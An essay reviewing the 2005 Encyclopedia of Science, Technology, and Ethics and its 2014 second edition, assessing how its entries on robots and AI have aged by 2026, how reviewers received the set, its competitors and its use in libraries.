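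The second heading is also the title of Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* (1992). Danielson built moral players for a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. His moral players did better than their amoral competitors, and he used this result to support the view that morality is rational and made by people. The encyclopedia entry shares the book's title but may not make the same argument. Danielson calls his players "robots", but they wouldn't count as robots under Sparrow's definition because they exist only in virtual games.

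A tournament like this can show that players who need each other benefit from cooperating. It is less reassuring about machines that don't need us, which Sparrow discusses last. He writes that the question of which rules robots should obey would become especially urgent if intelligent robots could reproduce themselves and so threaten the human species. If researchers are close to creating machines that are more intelligent than humans and may compete with them for dominance over the planet, he considers the decision to create them momentous and thinks researchers should make it only after "extensive public deliberation".

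This demand stands out because most of the entry consists of questions. Sparrow doesn't say who should deliberate, or who could stop a laboratory if the public said no. He made the demand despite doubting the predictions because, as the 2004 paper explains, he thought it best to start discussing the ethics early. Computer scientists had greatly exceeded pundits' expectations before.

### The 2005 judgements in late 2026

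Sparrow called Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil's claims that robots would soon be conscious and intelligent "arguably exaggerated". Moravec expected machines to be more intelligent than humans by 2050, but in an article for the Encyclopædia Britannica, Moravec (2003) described the minds of the first "intelligent" factory robots and the new robot vacuum cleaners as "insectlike".

His forecast about intelligence no longer looks exaggerated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (early 2026 version) reports that machine-learning systems have often gone from 10 percent of human performance to better than human within a few years. The entry predicts a change as fundamental as the industrial revolution if progress continues at this rate. Sparrow's judgement on intelligence is now out of date, but whether any machine is conscious remains in dispute.

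He was more accurate about physical robots. Typical industrial robots still follow fixed scripts with very little sensory input, according to the same survey, and only a very small proportion of robots have a human shape, although the use of AI in robotics is increasing. The largest advances came in software, which Sparrow's definition excluded. In 2005, the chatbots that Danielson mentions in passing were a better indication of where machine intelligence was heading than robots were.

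Johnson's remark in *Computer Ethics* that many of the original hopes of AI researchers "have not come to fruition" was accurate when she wrote it but is now out of date. The field had almost given up on general intelligence after the "AI winters" of about 1975 to 1995, when research ran into serious problems. Danielson describes in *Turing Tests* how people lowered their opinion of chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov. They decided that chess was easy to mechanise and that the really difficult tasks were those embedded in human life. (He credits Deep Blue with victories in both 1996 and 1997, but Kasparov won the 1996 match.) Conversation is one of those tasks, and large language models can now do it. In early 2026, the Stanford survey still described it as an open question whether AI was on course for general intelligence. That doubt is much narrower than Johnson's,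 and later progress has weakened it further.

The designers of some language models have claimed that their systems pass Turing's test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* objects that no reported test has met all the conditions Turing specified. This dispute is mostly about the rules, since nobody doubts that the models can converse. Their fluency matters more for Sparrow's 2004 paper, which assumed that a machine able to pass the test would also be self-conscious and have projects that mattered to it. Fluent conversation now looks like weak evidence for either quality. Sparrow allowed for this, and said that his argument would then apply to whatever machines did have those qualities.

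The most dated judgement is that "little serious philosophical work" existed on when robots would deserve moral concern and what rights they should have. It was fair in 2005, despite exceptions such as a 2000 article on artificial moral agents that Danielson cites. According to the Stanford survey, the first publications on robot ethics appeared in the early 2000s, and more has probably been published on the ethics of AI and robotics since early 2020 than in all the years before. Moral status and superintelligence are now standard headings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has a section on the "relational approach", which bases a machine's moral standing on how people relate to it. Sparrow defended a closely related view in 2004 but left it out of his encyclopedia entry.

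The questions in these entries have held up better than the forecasts. Philosophers still disagree about whether capacities or relationships give a being its moral status. The Internet Encyclopedia still lists the future of work and the effect of AI on personal relationships among its debates. Researchers are still trying to build machines that can reason morally, as Stenseke (2025) did in *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University.

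Sparrow's call for public deliberation is the hardest to assess. The Stanford survey describes the debate on AI policy as political, legal and technical, and largely separate from philosophy. It also reports that large AI companies typically had an ethics or safety committee but dismantled most of these committees in the 2020s. Sparrow wanted the deliberation to come first, but companies are investing enormous sums in general AI while it continues.

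## How reviewers received it and what the second edition changed

Independent reviews of the 2005 edition are scarce. The two most detailed came out in 2006, and neither mentions the entries on robots or artificial intelligence. Both reviewers were more concerned with whether readers could find what they needed in the four volumes.

### Two reviews and a quotation

Witte and Cargill's survey in *College & Research Libraries* includes a review signed A. M., probably Anice Mills, the only person on the survey's staff list with those initials. A. M. thought that recent ethical lapses in research had made such an encyclopedia necessary, and highly recommended it as authoritative. Most of A. M.'s praise was for the features that help readers find things, especially the introductory essays, the List of Articles and the Topical Outline. A. M. called the entries "fairly brief" but thought they gave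 students a good overview of a topic.

This is a librarian's judgement, and A. M. doesn't discuss the argument of any single entry. The review is therefore good evidence that students could find an entry, but much weaker evidence that the entry would be correct.

A. M.'s one reservation was that an encyclopedia can never be as topical as the news. The last event in the chronology is the cloning of a human embryo in South Korea in 2004. A year later Woo-Suk Hwang, the researcher responsible, publicly apologised for ethical lapses, errors and possible fraud. In January 2006 Seoul National University concluded that Hwang's team had fabricated data in the 2004 paper. The chronology therefore ends with one of the best-known research frauds of its time, listed as a real result. The editors could hardly have known, because the set came out late in 2005, as the scandal was breaking. A. M. still called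 the cloning a "breakthrough" in a review published eight months after the university's finding.

Erin Moore Daly, of the philosophy department at the University of North Texas, describes the contents in more detail in the journal *Science Studies*. She reports nearly 700 signed articles of 250 to 5,000 words by 473 scholars, figures that A. M. leaves out. She calls the set a pioneer, having looked for ethics in other reference works. The twenty-volume *McGraw-Hill Encyclopedia of Science and Technology* (1997) had 7,100 articles but none on ethics, and its index of 170,000 entries didn't list the subject either. This shows only that reference works on science neglected ethics. The only ethics reference work she mentions is the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics*, so she doesn't compare Mitcham's set with its closest competitors.

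Daly was surprised to find no entry on physics or biology. Mitcham explained that other entries, such as "Bioethics" and "Nuclear Ethics", covered them at length. She accepted that a work "not meant to be comprehensive" has to divide up knowledge somewhat arbitrarily, though the publisher was advertising this one as comprehensive. She also thought the alphabetical order conflicted with the aim of breaking down barriers between disciplines, because it separates related subjects again. Only complete cross-references can repair this, and Johnson's are incomplete.

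Daly also complained that a few entries, including those on Chernobyl and the Three Gorges Dam, were polemical, because Mitcham had chosen to include provocative arguments instead of insisting on plain information. She thought this was perhaps more honest, given the controversial subjects. That may be true for scholars, who will recognise a one-sided article and look for the other side, but A. M. was recommending the set to students just starting on a topic, who may read nothing else about it.

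Searching the journal's online record for reviews of Mitcham's set won't turn up Daly's name. The record lists pages 93–100 under Mitcham and Mohleji (2006), *Science, Technology, and Society*, a review of a rival encyclopedia that begins on the page where Daly's review ends.

Gale's page for Holbrook and Mitcham's second edition quotes a third review, which called the 2005 edition "a treasure trove for beginning literacy" in its subjects. Gale credits the quotation to "Catholic World (2006)" without naming the reviewer or the issue. It may have meant *Catholic Library World*, a librarians' journal that reviews reference books, because *The Catholic World*, a magazine published by the Paulist Fathers, closed in the 1990s. The quotation alone doesn't show whether the reviewer also had complaints, but it fits A. M.'s view that the set suits beginners.

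Daly reports that the New York Public Library put the set on its 2006 "Best of Reference" list. This is a better sign of approval because the librarians had no stake in selling the set, though Daly doesn't give their reasons for choosing it.

### The competition

Ruth Chadwick's *Concise Encyclopedia of the Ethics of New Technologies* (2001) was much smaller than Mitcham's set, at 404 pages. Hasman's review in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, titled *The Concise Encyclopedia of the Ethical Assessment of New Technologies*, praised the layout. Each article opens with an outline, a glossary and a short summary, which makes it easy for a newcomer to follow. But Hasman wanted longer bibliographies, and thought the choice of topics favoured medicine and biotechnology so strongly that readers might suppose most ethical questions arose there. Mitcham's set is stronger on both points, because many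 of its bibliographies are annotated and it covers far more than medicine.

Barber's *Encyclopedia of ethics in science and technology* (2002) was closer in subject, and libraries give it the same classification number as the second edition of Mitcham's work. Its single volume has more than 400 entries, including one on Internet and information ethics, and covers Chernobyl as well as odder subjects such as voodoo deaths and research into extrasensory perception. Its catalogue summary describes all entries as "written in an objective manner". A school library could reasonably have preferred it to a four-volume set that cost $450 and had more opinionated entries.

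The third rival, Sal Restivo's *Science, Technology, and Society: An Encyclopedia*, came out from Oxford University Press in the same year as Mitcham's. Its 133 articles, by 131 contributors, run from about 1,000 to 6,000 words, so most are probably longer than Mitcham's. It also seems to have attracted more scholarly attention. Besides Mitcham and Mohleji, its reviewers included Slaton (2006) in *Isis*, a journal of the history of science, Mehta (2008) in *Science, Technology, and Society*, and Jon Turney in *Times Higher Education* ("High-tech fundamentals," 2006). The attention may reflect the book's place in an established academic field with its own journals, and not necessarily its quality, since Mitcham was trying to join several fields together.

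The reviewers disagreed about who would use Restivo's volume. Turney doubted that it would help high-school students and recommended it to undergraduates and professionals. Mehta expected doctoral students preparing for examinations to benefit most. Mehta also thought an encyclopedia was worth publishing even when so much information was free online, because readers still needed editors to supply context and help them judge what was reliable. Turney wasn't convinced that Restivo's editors had done enough of this. "Science policy, development of" has no cross-reference to "Government and science", 380 pages away, and "The atomic age" gets three columns while "Media and medicine" gets six pages.

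Mitcham reviewed this direct competitor with Shali Mohleji of the University of Colorado. They don't mention his own encyclopedia, which the journal covered on the preceding pages. In a generous review, they praise Restivo's introduction as a quick tutorial for newcomers, along with the international range of the contributions and the mixture of activism and scholarship. They even commend the book for not trying hard to be theoretically unified. Their main criticism is that it should have covered the unintended consequences of technology more fully, perhaps in a separate article.

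Mitcham's encyclopedia does well by most of these standards. Both reviewers singled out the introductory essays, and the work doesn't try to impose one theory. Some entries focus on unintended consequences, including Sparrow's discussion of military robots. The work's international range is harder to judge. Daly was impressed by the variety of nationalities, religions and cultures, but Gale later said it revised the work partly to make it "more global".

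Daly complains about the lack of ethics in Restivo's book, though oddly Mitcham and Mohleji don't. Daly found an entry on medical values and two on professional responsibility, but no sustained discussion of ethical theory. If she is right, the two encyclopedias competed less than their titles suggest, and a library had good reason to buy both.

### The second edition

For the second edition, J. Britt Holbrook, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took over as editor-in-chief, and Mitcham became associate editor. The new title, *Ethics, Science, Technology, and Engineering: A Global Resource*, drops "Encyclopedia," moves "Ethics" to the front, and adds "Engineering" at the end, but keeps the initials ESTE.

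The second edition's title reflects two of its main changes. Gale promised several new entries on engineering, which the first edition covered but didn't mention in its title. *Engineering Design Ethics* (2014), for example, is about four pages long. To make the work more global, the editors brought in consultants from ethics centres on six continents. The composite entries served the same aim by presenting topics such as environmental ethics from several parts of the world. They were also a sensible response to a problem Daly had noticed, because they group related articles regardless of alphabetical order.

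Holbrook has reported nearly 200 new entries, compared with Gale's "more than 150". Gale's figure may have been an early estimate, since its page describes the revision as still in progress, or the two may have counted differently. The back cover of Holbrook and Mitcham's edition lists "Monitoring, Surveillance, and Spying" among the new topics, but the 2005 edition already had McQuade and Danielson's "Monitoring and Surveillance".

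They also differ on how much of the old text changed. Gale promised "hundreds of revised entries", while Holbrook's announcement said the editors had revised and updated every one. Some of the revisions must have been light. The second edition's entry on Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, cites nothing published after 1998, though this matters little because Spengler died in 1936. The entry on sports needed more updating because it discusses doping and new equipment.

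The second edition's back cover names sixteen new topics. Several, such as fracking and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, had become prominent only since the first edition. More than half concern computers, information or security, including cybersecurity, identity theft, biometrics, social media and crowdsourcing. In 2005 Johnson worried mainly about organisations building up records on individuals. By 2014 people were also posting about their own lives on social media, and criminals were stealing their identities.

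*Drones* (2014) is the new entry closest in subject to the older ones on robots. Monash University, where Sparrow worked, lists it among its publications without naming the author. Giving drones a separate entry let the editors cover armed drones without settling Sparrow's doubt about whether remote-controlled devices are robots.

The back cover's list doesn't include artificial intelligence or robots. The 2005 edition already had entries on both, which the editors may have kept, and if Holbrook's announcement is accurate, they updated any they did keep. Neither the back cover nor Gale's page shows what happened to "Artificial Intelligence", "Robots and Robotics" or "Artificial Morality", any of which could have gone into a composite entry. The omission does suggest that in 2014 the publisher didn't expect AI to help sell an encyclopedia of ethics, as a publisher probably would now.

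Korb's six-page entry, *Ethics of AI* (2007), had already given the subject a clearer heading in the *Encyclopedia of Information Ethics and Security*, a rival to Mitcham's set in its coverage of computers. The second edition also competed with a larger work on applied ethics in general, Chadwick's *Encyclopedia of Applied Ethics*, which reappeared in 2012 with 3,464 pages at a price of $995. According to *Library Journal*, its editor reprinted some articles from the first edition because she considered them classics. This was franker than claiming to have updated everything.

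### Who used it

Library catalogues list the encyclopedia at community colleges and public libraries as well as research universities. Texas A&M University has the 2005 edition in print and the second edition as an e-book. Waubonsee Community College in Illinois also lists the second edition, edited by Holbrook and Mitcham, and five public libraries in New Jersey offer the first edition through Gale's online reference collection.

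Library records are poor evidence that anyone read the encyclopedia. Wellesley College provides Holbrook and Mitcham's edition through two Gale databases on environmental studies and global issues, so it may never have chosen the encyclopedia separately. Taylor's University in Malaysia has a full catalogue record for the 2005 edition but no physical copy attached to it. A count of libraries would give both the same weight as a library that bought the printed volumes for $450.

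There is even less evidence from teaching. The Texas A&M record for Holbrook and Mitcham's edition only repeats the publisher's claim that it supports courses. A syllabus that assigned particular entries would be far better evidence.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of readership. University publication lists, such as the one with Weijer's entry, record what contributors wrote, not who read it. Monash lists *Drones* under the 2005 title, with Mitcham as the only editor, so a search for the second edition by its correct title would miss it. Citations probably miss many more readers who use the free reprints on Encyclopedia.com, because students who cite the reprints may credit the website instead of the encyclopedia.

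The set doesn't seem to have become a standard authority, at least on AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey described the ethics of AI and robotics as a very young field with "no authoritative overviews". That judgement applied to the whole field, and the set's three-page entry from 2005 was unlikely to change it.
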